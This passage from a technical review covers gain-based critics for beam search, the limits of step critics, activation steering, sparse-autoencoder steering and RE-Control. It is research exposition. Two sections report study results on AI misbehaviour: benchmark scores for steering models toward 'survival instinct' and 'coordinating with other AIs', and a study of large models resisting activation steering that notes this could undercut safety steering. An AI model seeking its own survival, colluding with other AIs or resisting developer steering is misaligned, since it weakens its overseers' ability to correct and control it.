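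### Correct steps and useful steps

A correct step can still leave most of the difficulty ahead, while an incomplete or unusual one may contain the key idea. Zhou, Cao and Ye (2026), in *From Correctness to Utility*, therefore train a critic to predict how much a prefix helps. They define the gain of a prefix p on a problem x as

g(x, p) = q(x, p) − q(x, ∅)

where q(x, p) is the probability that a model solves the problem when it continues from p, and q(x, ∅) is the probability that it does so from scratch.

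The project page *Gain-based prefix evaluation for LLM reasoning* uses the problem of finding x² + y² when x + y = 10 and xy = 21. One good prefix rewrites the target as (x + y)² − 2xy, which leaves 100 − 42 = 58 to compute. Another correct prefix might start from y = 10 − x, which leaves a quadratic equation to solve. Suppose a small model solves the problem in 4 of 8 attempts from scratch, 7 of 8 after the first prefix and 5 of 8 after the second. The gains are 0.375 and 0.125, though a perfect judge of correctness would give both prefixes full marks. A prefix containing the guess x = 6 and y = 4, which contradicts xy = 21, would probably have a negative gain.

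To measure gains, Zhou and colleagues collected 20,000 solutions from seven models and cut them at several points to make prefixes. Six small "student" models each completed every prefix eight times. The researchers rescaled each student's gains, averaged them over the students and turned the averages into 280,000 comparisons between prefixes of the same problem. Some pairs came from one solution cut at different points, and others from different solutions cut to similar lengths, so that the critic could not score prefixes by length alone. The critic, built on a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, learned to give the better prefix the higher score. Generating the 6.7 million completions took an estimated 18.5 times less compute than producing Math-Shepherd's labels.

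Subtracting the success rate from scratch does not change which of two prefixes scores higher for a student, because both prefixes belong to the same problem and the baseline cancels. In the example, the two prefixes differ by 0.25 in both gain and plain success rate. Training and beam search compare prefixes only within a problem, so any advantage over a critic of plain success rates must come almost entirely from other choices, such as averaging over six students or learning from pairs.

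The same score can also mean different things for different problems, and the model card for *PUM*, the released critic, warns that *PUM* is not a calibrated judge of correctness.

### The beam search

Zhou and colleagues tested the critic with two policy models, the models that write the solutions: Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The search has a budget N of 4, 8, 20 or 100 candidates per stage and works as follows:

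1. The policy model writes N openings of up to 256 tokens each. It writes in chunks of 64 tokens and stops early at a natural boundary, such as the end of a sentence.
2. The critic scores every prefix.
3. The search keeps the b unfinished prefixes with the highest scores and drops the rest.
4. The policy model writes N/b continuations of each surviving prefix, which again gives N candidates. With N = 20 and b = 5, each survivor gets four.
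5. The search repeats the scoring, pruning and writing for up to 24 stages. A solution is finished when it contains a boxed answer, reaches 4,096 tokens or ends by itself.
6. The search returns the highest-scoring finished solution that has a boxed answer.

The comparison included three other critics with the same 4-billion-parameter base model. One was a standard step critic, and another, the value critic, predicted the value of each prefix. The third, from *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025), links the scores of partial solutions to the final outcome. The table gives accuracy on MATH500 and on GAOKAO2023, a test based on the Chinese university entrance examination.

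| Policy model and critic | MATH500, N = 4 | N = 20 | N = 100 | GAOKAO2023, N = 4 | N = 20 | N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, step | 66.4% | 72.8% | 69.2% | 58.7% | 61.6% | 42.3% |
| Qwen, value | 65.6% | 68.2% | 66.0% | 56.9% | 63.9% | 65.5% |
| Qwen, outcome-linked | 67.6% | 73.8% | 74.6% | 57.9% | 64.9% | 66.9% |
| Qwen, gain | 71.8% | 77.6% | 78.0% | 61.0% | 68.6% | 71.4% |
| Llama, step | 43.2% | 40.0% | 23.0% | 39.0% | 41.0% | 27.0% |
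| Llama, value | 42.8% | 48.2% | 53.0% | 35.1% | 45.2% | 43.9% |
| Llama, outcome-linked | 50.2% | 57.8% | 65.6% | 41.3% | 47.8% | 53.2% |
| Llama, gain | 57.4% | 68.0% | 73.6% | 44.9% | 55.1% | 63.9% |

The gain critic was also best at N = 8, on both tests and with both models. At N = 100 it led the next-best critic by 3.4 to 10.7 points. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of gain, because only the value critic learned from the same pool of solutions as the gain critic. The step critic and the outcome-linked critic learned from Math-Shepherd's data.

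The standard step critic shows clear over-optimisation. With Llama on MATH500, raising the budget from 4 to 100 cut accuracy from 43.2% to 23.0%. The paper's examples suggest one cause. On a tangent-line problem, the step critic favoured a solution that repeated its plans for 1,122 tokens and never gave a boxed answer. The gain critic chose a 318-token solution with the right slope, but an algebra mistake in the last line made the final answer wrong.

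These results leave out majority voting, the usual low-compute alternative. Zhou and colleagues included it only when choosing among complete solutions, with up to 128 samples. In that comparison, the gain critic was the best or nearly the best method, and its lead was clearest with many samples, where voting often stopped improving. They did not test whether beam search with the gain critic beats voting at the same compute budget.

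Another comparison supports training critics on final answers. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) ran beam search with Qwen3-1.7B on the same two tests. The paper's own critic, which learns from both step labels and final answers, did best overall. But a critic trained only on final answers was competitive, while one trained on pseudo-labels for steps did much worse.

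### Where step critics fail

Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, compared beam search with voting. They used Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and its companion step critic on 23 sets of mathematics problems. Average accuracy was 71.4% for a majority vote over eight solutions, 72.7% for choosing the best of eight by the critic's final score, and 71.9% for beam search. The beam search extended four prefixes six times each, so it generated far more text than either other method.

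At least one of the eight solutions was right 79.8% of the time, so the critic often failed to pick an available right answer. Its scores were also less reliable early in a solution. Their correlation with the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end but 0.37 ten steps earlier. Beam search depends on those early scores, while best-of-N can use scores from the end. The correlation was also lower on problem sets the critic had not been trained on. The study covers only one pair of model and critic, so a better critic might make the search worthwhile.

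Pruning is risky even with a good critic, because the search cannot recover a dropped prefix. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a review, notes that learned critics generally cannot guarantee that a dropped prefix was hopeless. Rohatgi and colleagues construct a case where beam search fails even with an error-free value function. Unless the beam width is exponential in the length of the text, the search has discarded every candidate with the necessary opening by the halfway point.

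#### Long solutions and new subjects

Step critics are less reliable on long solutions. If a critic has an independent 5% chance of wrongly rejecting each sound step, it will reject at least one step in 23% of sound five-step solutions and 64% of sound twenty-step ones. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general version. Under assumptions about how errors vary and correlate between steps, a step critic's expected squared error, on a log scale, grows at least in proportion to the number of steps. For a critic that judges the whole solution at once, the paper proves an error bound that does not depend on length.

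Long solutions also give a model more chances to correct itself. In the mathematics data that Lee and colleagues examined, 15.3% of solutions contained a wrong step but ended in the right answer. Step critics did badly on these because they are usually trained to treat everything after the first error as wrong. Larger step critics did even worse. The gain critic is not trained this way, so it can still give a high score to a prefix that corrects an early mistake.

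Outside mathematics, step critics lose much of their advantage. Lee and colleagues had critics choose among complete solutions in 14 subjects, including law and health. Step critics had beaten simple whole-solution critics in mathematics but only matched them across these subjects. The most reliable critic wrote out a check of the whole solution before giving its verdict, which took over 100 times as long per solution. Labelling errors are one likely reason for the step critics' decline, since a language model had labelled the steps. The standard step critic was very sensitive to such errors when Lee and colleagues deliberately flipped labels in mathematics data.

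Training a critic for a new subject can help, but not reliably. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) trained a step critic for logical reasoning and compared it with a majority vote over eight solutions. With a Qwen model, the critic beat voting on six of seven datasets and averaged 61.5%, against 54.0% for voting. With a Llama model, it did worse than voting on four. The paper reports Llama averages of 59.1% for the critic and 57.4% for voting, but the seven voting scores it lists average 60.9%. *ContextPRM* (2025) instead trains the critic to judge whether each step follows coherently from its context, and reports consistent gains outside mathematics.

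#### Unfamiliar policy models

A critic can also fail on familiar problems if a different model writes the solutions. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) reports that Llama models tend to write fewer, more structured steps than Qwen models. A critic trained on one style may misjudge the other.

The gain critic transferred fairly well in one test. Zhou and colleagues used it to choose among complete solutions by Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a stronger model than any used to build the critic's training data, and accuracy still rose with the number of samples. But a version of the critic that gave more weight to weak students worked better for Llama-3.1-8B, while one that favoured strong students worked better for the 32-billion-parameter model. This may be because a hint that helps a weak model adds nothing for one that can already apply the method.

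### Models that already reason at length

Reasoning models often abandon an approach and start again, so it is hard to say what counts as a step in their traces. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) notes that collecting enough labels for long chains is difficult because rollouts require so much computation.

Critics trained on ordinary solutions add little for reasoning models. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Is PRM Necessary?*, used a 72-billion-parameter step critic to choose among answers from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, two strong reasoning models of the time. With 64 samples, the critic matched majority voting exactly on all three competitions for both models. When the models judged their own answers, they beat voting in three of the six cases, by 3.3 to 6.6 points, and tied in the rest. They still judged solutions to hard problems poorly. On one problem, QwQ-32B accepted 55 of its 64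 solutions, of which 2 were right.

Critics trained on long reasoning do better, such as the one from *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden States as Early Signals*, trained a two-layer network to predict correctness from the policy model's hidden state at the end of each step, without changing that state. It needed only 10,000 solutions by the model it would judge. Both papers used their critics to weight votes and compared them with the same 7-billion-parameter step critic, which had learned from ordinary solutions:

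| Policy model and test | Plain vote | Ordinary step critic | Critic trained on long traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-1.5B, four competitions | 39.7% | 39.8% | 43.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 | 86.7% | 87.5% | 90.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, HMMT 2025 | 65.0% | 67.5% | 71.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, science questions | 68.1% | 68.7% | 69.2% |
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2025 | 83.3% | 83.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 70.0% | 71.7% | 75.8% |
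| DeepSeek-8B, science questions | 67.1% | 66.4% | 68.5% |

The first row comes from *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, which also used its critic to guide a beam search. The search raised accuracy from 43.2% to 45.7%. Weighting the votes therefore accounted for more than half of the six-point gain over plain voting, and the search accounted for the rest. The search worked best with blocks of 4,096 tokens, sixteen times the longest segment that Zhou and colleagues used, and accuracy fell when the critic intervened more often.

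A critic can also judge how a whole reasoning trace is organised. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* that step scores miss how a trace branches and returns to earlier ideas. They trained a critic on pairs of traces that both reached the right answer, so it had to learn which was better reasoned. Choosing traces by its scores improved results by up to 19.3%.

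The benefit may shrink as policy models improve. In the value-guided search, the same small critic raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average from 50.5% to 56.4%, but a 14-billion-parameter model's average only from 59.6% to 61.0%. On AIME 2025, the larger model scored 59.6% with the search and 67.0% with plain voting. The critic was trained on completions from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and the paper recommends training a new critic on completions from a model about as capable as the one it will guide.

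## Steering vectors: adding a fixed direction to the hidden states

A developer computes a steering vector once from example texts, then adds it to the model's hidden states at every token. Adding it takes almost no extra time, and unlike most guided decoding, the method needs no critic, reward model or extra candidates. The drawback is that the same vector has to suit every prompt.

### Computing and adding the vector

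The standard recipe starts with two sets of texts, one that shows the desired behaviour and one that does not. The developer runs both through the model, records a hidden state for each text at a chosen layer, averages each set and subtracts:

v = mean of h(texts with the behaviour) − mean of h(texts without it)

While the model writes, the developer replaces each hidden state h at the chosen layer with

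h + αv

where α is the steering strength. A negative α pushes the text away from the behaviour.

Real hidden states have thousands of dimensions, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the goal is cheerful text, and the developer has a cheerful and a gloomy version of three short texts:

| Text | Cheerful | Gloomy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| About a holiday | (3, 1) | (1, 2) | (2, −1) |
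| About a job | (5, 2) | (2, 0) | (3, 2) |
| About a meal | (4, 3) | (0, 1) | (4, 2) |
| Average | (4, 2) | (1, 1) | (3, 1) |

The steering vector is (3, 1). The first coordinate is higher in every cheerful version. The second rises in two pairs and falls in one, so it may reflect these particular texts more than cheerfulness. With more pairs, such accidental differences tend to average out.

If the model reaches the state (1, 3), steering at α = 1 moves that state to (4, 4). Suppose this is the pre-logit state, and the rows of W for "lovely" and "dreadful" are (0.5, 0) and (−0.5, 0). Steering then raises the logit of "lovely" by 1.5 and lowers the logit of "dreadful" by 1.5, so the odds of "lovely" against "dreadful" grow by a factor of e³, or about 20. Most researchers steer at an earlier layer, where the effect on the logits is less direct. At α = 5 the state would be (16, 8), far from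 all six examples, and such unnatural states can degrade the text.

Three methods established this approach. Activation Addition, introduced by Turner and colleagues in 2023, subtracts the hidden states of two contrasting prompts. Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA), by Rimsky and colleagues, averages the difference over many pairs, as in the table. Inference-Time Intervention (ITI), by Li and colleagues, trains linear classifiers, or probes, on the model's activations to find a direction associated with truthful answers. The original ITI edits only selected attention heads. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a simpler version that trains one classifier to separate the two sets of texts and adds its direction to the whole hidden state.

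### Steering with sparse-autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) offers a large stock of ready-made directions. It is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's hidden states from a few active features at a time, chosen from a very large set. An encoder turns the hidden state into feature activations z, and a decoder turns them back into an approximate hidden state:

z = σ(h W_enc + b_enc)

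ĥ = z W_dec + b_dec

The function σ sets weak activations to zero. Each feature f has its own row in W_dec, which is its direction d_f in the space of hidden states. Many features respond to a recognisable subject, such as baseball, but the training uses no labels, so the features have to be labelled afterwards, usually by a language model.

To steer, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, set one feature's activation to a chosen value α, decode the result and add back whatever the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct. Most of the terms cancel, which leaves

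h + (α − z_f) d_f

where z_f is the feature's original activation. The edit therefore also follows a fixed direction, but its size depends on the text. With α = 10, it adds 10 d_f if the feature is inactive and only 3 d_f if its activation is already 7.

The main practical difference is that the difference-in-means method computes a direction for a chosen behaviour, while SAE steering searches a set of existing directions for one that matches the behaviour. SAE steering can therefore fail because of a wrong label, even if the direction itself works.

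### AxBench: steering against prompting

The simplest way to get cheerful text is to ask for it in the prompt. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared prompting, fine-tuning and several ways of steering on two instruction-following models, Gemma-2 2B and 9B. The task was to include a given concept in answers to ordinary instructions. For each layer they tested, they took 500 concepts from the labels of SAE features. For each concept, they used five instructions to choose the steering strength and another five for scoring.

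A language-model judge rated every answer 0, 1 or 2 for three qualities: whether it included the concept, whether it followed the instruction and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5. If any of the three ratings is zero, the overall score is zero, so a fluent answer that lacks the concept and an incoherent answer full of it both score zero.

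| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| LoRA | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference in means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE feature | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Linear probe | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.099 |

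Prompting beat all the methods in the last four rows, which Wu and colleagues class as representation-based. LoRA is ordinary fine-tuning with a small number of added weights. LoReFT trains small edits to the hidden states, and AxBench counts it as fine-tuning too. LoReFT beat prompting in one column, by 0.003. On the larger model, prompting improved by about half, probably because larger models follow instructions better, while difference in means hardly changed.

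Wu and colleagues' own method, ReFT-r1, came closest among the representation-based methods. It also adds a single direction, but learns it through training instead of computing it from averages. Its scores were two to three times those of difference in means. Much of the weakness of difference in means therefore comes from how it finds the direction.

Difference in means did much better at the other task in *AxBench*, detecting whether a text contains a concept, where it was among the best methods. A direction that detects a property well can therefore still be poor at producing it. *Future Probe Controlled Generation* builds on this by using hidden states to choose between sentences, and compares this approach directly with steering.

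#### How far later work has closed the gap

Poor choice of features explains part of the SAE's low score. Jørgensen and Hansen chose features using Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts by subject. They measured how well each feature's activity predicted each tag, dropped features with little influence on the model's output, and kept the 50 best matches. On Gemma-2 9B, these features scored about as high for several sites as LoRA had in AxBench. A random sample of 100 features, used with their published labels, scored about as poorly as AxBench had reported.

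Prompting still did better than steering. The results are also not directly comparable with AxBench's, because the tags were simpler concepts and prompting, too, scored higher on them than in AxBench. Jørgensen and Hansen also tuned the strength separately for each feature, whereas AxBench used one strength for all features. They describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to the model and see more use for it in research than in products.

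AxBench's choice of task may also favour prompting, since developers train these models to follow instructions such as "mention baseball". In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered broader properties of text, namely the topic, sentiment, readability and toxicity of summaries written by 13 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. They report that steering gave stronger control than prompting on small models and about equal control on large ones.

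However, the advantage on small models depends on high steering strengths. On a sentiment scale from −1 to 1, neutral summaries by Llama-3.2-1B averaged −0.08. Prompting for a positive summary raised this to 0.27, while steering raised it to 0.20 at α = 1 and 0.79 at α = 2. Steering had a clearly stronger effect than prompting only at α = 2, where text quality had started to decline. Unlike AxBench's combined score, a sentiment score does not account for that decline.

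### Incoherence and invented facts at high strength

Braun and colleagues computed their vectors from 100 contrasting pairs per property, except for topics, which had 49. To measure side effects, they had a language model rate 250 summaries at each strength from 0 to 1. These are the results of steering toward simpler language:

| Strength α | Simplicity | Faithfulness to the source | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
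| 0 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| 1.5 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.27 |

The weakest setting produced the whole gain in simplicity with almost no damage to the text. Stronger settings only made the text worse, and at α = 5 the summaries were less simple than those written without steering. This resembles the milder failure of ARGS, in which raising the reward weight too far eventually lowered the reward.

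When steering damages a model's output, the first sign is often an invented fact that fits the steering direction. Braun and colleagues checked 25 news summaries per setting by hand. For Llama-3.2-1B, 4 unsteered summaries contradicted the article, compared with 10 steered toward negative sentiment and 9 toward positive, both at a strength of 1.5. For Llama-3.1-8B, the counts were 1, 3 and 4. One article reported criticism of the airline Finnair over its statements about flying in Ukrainian airspace. With positive steering, the smaller model wrote that people had praised Finnair for reassuring its passengers.

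At higher steering strengths, the text breaks down into repetition. This was worst when steering toward toxicity, which the models' safety training discourages. Steering alone had little effect on toxicity below a strength of about 2, and above that the summaries often became strings of repeated swear words.

Combining a steering vector with a prompt allows a lower steering strength. With Gemma-3 12B, a strength of 0.5 plus an instruction shifted sentiment by about as much as a strength of 1.5 without the instruction. Braun and colleagues also tried skipping the edit whenever the hidden state already lay far enough along the steering direction. This reduced the damage but weakened control. RE-Control instead computes a new edit for each prefix.

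### Losing other abilities

A steered model can also get worse at tasks unrelated to the behaviour. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) tested Auto Steer, Goodfire's tool for turning a request such as "be funny" into a set of SAE edits. The tool generates texts with and without the behaviour, finds the features that distinguish them and works out new values for these features. The test combined 14 behaviours with 171 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects. The models had to write out their reasoning before answering, and GPT-4o-mini rated this reasoning for coherence and the requested behaviour.

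| Model and method | Behaviour | Coherence (out of 5) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, no control | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64.1% |
| Llama 8B, prompting | 2.98 | 4.63 | 66.2% |
| Llama 8B, Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46.3% |
| Llama 8B, both | 3.86 | 2.52 | 52.9% |
| Llama 70B, no control | 3.09 | 4.95 | 85.5% |
| Llama 70B, prompting | 3.11 | 4.95 | 86.9% |
| Llama 70B, Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73.4% |
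| Llama 70B, both | 3.33 | 4.41 | 79.0% |

Auto Steer changed the behaviour more than prompting did, but it lowered accuracy by 18 points on the smaller model and 12 on the larger one. The drop varied widely between behaviours. Steering the smaller model to be "educational" cut its accuracy to 24.7%, about chance level for four-option questions. Some of the drop may come from formatting, because Sprejer and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if the model did not mark it in the required way.

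The prompting baseline was also weak. Asking the 70B model for the behaviour raised the score by only 0.02, so prompting's perfect record on coherence partly reflects how little it changed the model's behaviour. The results show that Auto Steer damages reasoning, but they don't show that a prompt could have produced the same change in behaviour without that damage.

The damage also depends on how the developer computes the vector. Ding and colleagues steered Llama-2-7B-chat toward eight behaviours, with the steering strength α set to 1, and measured changes in general ability. On RACE, a reading comprehension test, accuracy fell by an average of 0.3 points with CAA, which uses a plain difference in means, and 9.6 points with their version of ITI. It fell by 20.4 points with a vector from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the differences between paired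 texts vary most. On Llama-2-13B-chat, the losses were 0.4, 3.0 and 4.1 points.

### The choice of layer and source text

In AxBench, the same recipe scored 0.297 at layer 10 of Gemma-2 2B and 0.178 at layer 20. On the 9B model, it scored 0.322 at layer 20 and 0.158 at layer 31. Each layer was tested on a different set of concepts, but within each model, prompting scored almost the same on both sets, so the layer probably accounts for most of the drop. Developers usually find a good layer by trying several.

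The choice of example texts matters at least as much. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) varied only the hidden states used to build the vector. To get answers full of emoji, for instance, a developer could record hidden states from an instruction to use emoji followed by a question, from that prompt plus an answer, or from the answer alone. The developer could also use either the last token's state or the average over all tokens.

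The tests covered 20 target behaviours, including mentioning cats, sounding angry and refusing requests, and used three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Steering counted as a success if the answer showed the target behaviour and was still readable.

| Source text | Last token | Average over tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 47.6% | 33.3% |
| Prompt and answer | 24.8% | 42.6% |
| Answer only | 21.6% | 19.8% |

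The best source contained no examples of the behaviour, while the worst consisted entirely of them. Ye and colleagues explain that the last state of a prompt reflects what the model is about to write, which is what steering needs, while states within an answer mostly record what it has already written. The explanation also fits the second row, since the model may have no more of the behaviour left to produce at the last token of a finished answer.

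They then tried prompts that break off just before the target, such as "Mornings feel easier when I see my" for dogs. An instruction and three worked examples followed by such an unfinished sentence gave the best vectors for all three models. But they tried many layers and strengths and kept the best result for each source, so a developer who picks one setting in advance should expect weaker results. They note that an earlier study of a few personality traits reached a different conclusion about source texts.

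### Vectors that do nothing or the reverse

FaithSteer-BENCH chooses each method's strength once and keeps it fixed for all later tests, as a developer would have to do in a product. Each question has two options, one of which matches the behaviour the vector should promote. The table gives the average probability that Llama-2-7B-chat assigns to that option.

| Behaviour | No steering | CAA | PCA | ITI |
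|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing requests | 65% | 77% | 60% | 77% |
| Coordinating with other AIs | 37% | 52% | 49% | 55% |
| Preferring immediate rewards | 73% | 79% | 55% | 59% |
| Self-awareness | 55% | 59% | 51% | 56% |
| Survival instinct | 44% | 61% | 30% | 30% |

The PCA vector had the opposite of the intended effect on four of these five behaviours, and ITI on two. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so PCA's reversals may come from using the wrong sign. ITI's classifier does determine the sign, so its reversals need another explanation. On average, CAA raised the probability for each of the eight behaviours on all four models with full results, though sometimes by only two points. Judging by the accuracies, each behaviour was tested on only about 50 questions, so the smallest gains could be due to chance.

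A vector can raise the average and still have the wrong effect on some inputs. Braun and colleagues cite earlier work that found such reversals, as well as large differences in effect between inputs. The two-dimensional example suggests how this can happen. Suppose that for one unusual text, the cheerful version differs from the gloomy one by (−1, 1). Adding the vector (3, 1) then moves the state 3 units the wrong way on the first coordinate and 1 unit the right way on the second. If the later layers respond equally to the two coordinates for this text, the vector makes it gloomier.

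Ding and colleagues also changed the prompts while keeping the vector the same. With ordinary prompts, Llama-2-7B-chat steered with CAA averaged 77% on the refusal questions. Telling the model it was being evaluated raised this to 80%, and numbering the options instead of lettering them raised it to 79%. Instructing it to always side with humans and never coordinate with other AIs lowered the average to 63%, slightly below the unsteered model's score on ordinary prompts.

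The largest drop, to 51%, came from encoding the questions in Base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits. Guessing would give 50%, so the models may have failed to decode the questions, in which case we can learn little about steering from this result.

FaithSteer-BENCH grades steering methods pass or fail on control, general ability and robustness. On refusal, CAA and ITI failed the control test with all four models. CAA passed the ability test every time, and ITI never did. Only CAA on Gemma-7B passed the robustness test. The control test is strict, since it requires an average probability of at least 70% and a rise of at least 15 points, among other conditions. CAA raised refusal on Llama-2-13B-chat from 67% to 75%, too small a rise to pass, although some developers would find it useful.

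### Models that correct themselves while steered

A large model sometimes abandons an off-topic answer partway through and starts again, even though the steering vector is still active. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday and technical subjects while steering them toward unrelated SAE features. For each feature, they set the steering strength so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 for relevance.

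In one case, the researchers asked Llama-3.3-70B to explain how to calculate a probability while steering it toward body positions. It began with standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly sound explanation of probability. The first attempt scored 0 and the second 75. The steering still had some effect on the second attempt, which brought in a law of optics.

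This model restarted in 7.4% of its steered answers, and the last attempt was better than the first in 3.8% of all answers. For the other four models, which have 2 to 27 billion parameters, the last attempt was better in less than 1% of all answers. None of the 7,892 unsteered answers contained a restart, so steering caused the restarts. Vectors computed from contrasting Wikipedia texts produced a similar rate of 3.6%, so the effect is not limited to SAE features.

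It is unclear whether size explains the difference, because the 70B model was trained differently from the others. The researchers also steered it at an earlier point in the network, about 41% of the way through its layers compared with 48% to 62% for the others, which left more layers that could counteract the edit.

The model's reaction to its own off-topic text accounts for most of the restarts, and this is a simpler explanation than the model detecting the tampering with its hidden states. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the unsteered model an answer that had already gone off topic, it corrected itself in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model. About 95% of its corrections succeeded, compared with about 50% under steering, so the vector made self-correction harder.

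The relevant text a model writes after a restart should help keep it on topic, but this seems to explain only part of the improvement. When the researchers supplied relevant text of the same length under the same steering, the improvement was less than half as large as after a natural restart. They also found 26 SAE features associated with self-correction. Switching these off cut the share of answers with restarts from 7.4% to 5.5%, while switching off random features did not reduce it.

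The same tendency to self-correct could protect a model against tampering with its hidden states, or interfere with steering that a developer adds for safety. The experiments steered models only toward irrelevant topics, so they do not show whether models resist steering toward politeness or honesty, which rarely conflicts with the question. Prompting the 70B model to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic raised the share of successful corrections from 3.8% to 14.8%. Training Llama-3.1-8B on examples of self-correction made it restart more often, but its restarts were no more likely to succeed.

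## RE-Control: a critic that edits the hidden states

A developer can use a critic to find a new steering direction for each prefix, instead of adding one fixed vector everywhere. If the critic takes a hidden state as input, its gradient shows which small change to that state would raise the predicted reward fastest. Kong, Wang and colleagues (2024) built RE-Control on this idea in *Aligning Large Language Models with Representation Editing*. RE-Control uses the gradient to change the hidden state before the model proposes any candidates, whereas guided decoding uses a critic to rank candidates the model has already proposed.

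PPLM, an earlier method, also used gradients to change activations before each token, but it had to backpropagate through the language model. RE-Control edits the hidden state that the critic takes as input, so it only backpropagates through the critic, a network of two or three layers.

### Training the critic

Kong and colleagues borrow their framework from control theory, which deals with steering systems, such as vehicles, that change partly at random. In RE-Control, the system is the language model, the randomness comes from sampling tokens, and the control is a vector u added to the hidden state. Their theory allows edits to any of the model's stored states, but in the experiments they edited only the pre-logit state h.

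To collect training data, they had the unmodified model write one answer to each training prompt, scored it with a reward model and recorded h at every token. HH-RLHF has 161,000 training examples. The critic V then learns to minimise

loss = Σₜ ( V(hₜ) − vₜ )²

where the target vₜ is V(hₜ₊₁) before the end of the answer and the reward R(x, y) at the end. Training treats each target as a fixed number. This is the temporal-difference learning of CriticControl with λ = 0 and no discount.

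The critic estimates values for the unmodified model, so it doesn't account for the edits that RE-Control will make to later tokens. Control engineers often estimate the values again for the controlled system and then improve the control. Kong and colleagues stop after one round to stay close to the original model.

### One update by hand

At each token, u starts at zero, and RE-Control repeats the following update n times:

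u ← u + α ∇V(h + u)

The step size α sets how far each update moves along the gradient ∇V. The model then samples the next token using h + u instead of h.

Suppose that h has two dimensions and the critic is

V(h) = 10 − (h₁ − 4)² − (h₂ − 2)²

This function peaks at (4, 2), and its gradient is (2(4 − h₁), 2(2 − h₂)). At the state (1, 3), the gradient is (6, −2). With α = 0.1, the first update therefore adds (0.6, −0.2).

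| Updates | Edit u | State h + u | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | (1, 3) | 0 |
| 1 | (0.6, −0.2) | (1.6, 2.8) | 3.6 |
| 2 | (1.08, −0.36) | (2.08, 2.64) | 5.9 |
| 3 | (1.46, −0.49) | (2.46, 2.51) | 7.4 |

From the state (6, 2), the first update would be (−0.4, 0), which moves the first coordinate the other way. RE-Control can adapt to the prefix only because the critic is nonlinear. A linear critic would have the same gradient everywhere, so RE-Control would add a fixed steering vector.

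### Why the steps must be small

The formal objective subtracts a penalty of λ‖u‖² at every token, where ‖u‖ is the length of the edit. Kong and colleagues leave this penalty out of the update and rely on small steps and a limited number of updates to keep the edit short.

In the example, stopping early has the same effect as penalising the edit's length. Two updates cover 36% of the distance to the peak, as would the best penalised edit if λ were about 1.8. More updates correspond to a weaker penalty, and after 30 the state is almost at the peak. If α were 1, a single update would overshoot the peak, moving the state from (1, 3) to (7, 1), where V is again 0. With any larger α, each update would leave the state farther from the peak than the last.

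A short edit can still change the text a lot. Entesari and colleagues point out that edits of equal length can change the token probabilities by very different amounts. For example, an edit that raises every logit equally leaves the probabilities unchanged, while one of the same length that raises a single logit may change the next word.

The critic may also be wrong about edited states, since it was trained only on unedited ones. For example, a state may predict a high reward because the prompt was easy to answer, and moving another state toward it doesn't make a hard prompt easier. *AxBench* found a similar gap between detecting a concept and producing it.

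Kong and colleagues measured what happens when the edits become too large. As α grew, the average reward rose and then fell. As the number of updates grew, the reward rose, fell and rose again, while scores for diversity (how little an answer repeats itself) and coherence (how closely it relates to the prompt) dropped almost to zero. A developer who watched only the reward could mistake the second rise for an improvement.

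### The test against Controlled Decoding

The main experiment used the HH-RLHF dataset and the 7-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna and Falcon. The Controlled Decoding baseline used RE-Control's critic to score ten candidates for each token. Because both methods used the same critic, the comparison shows the effect of how each method used it.

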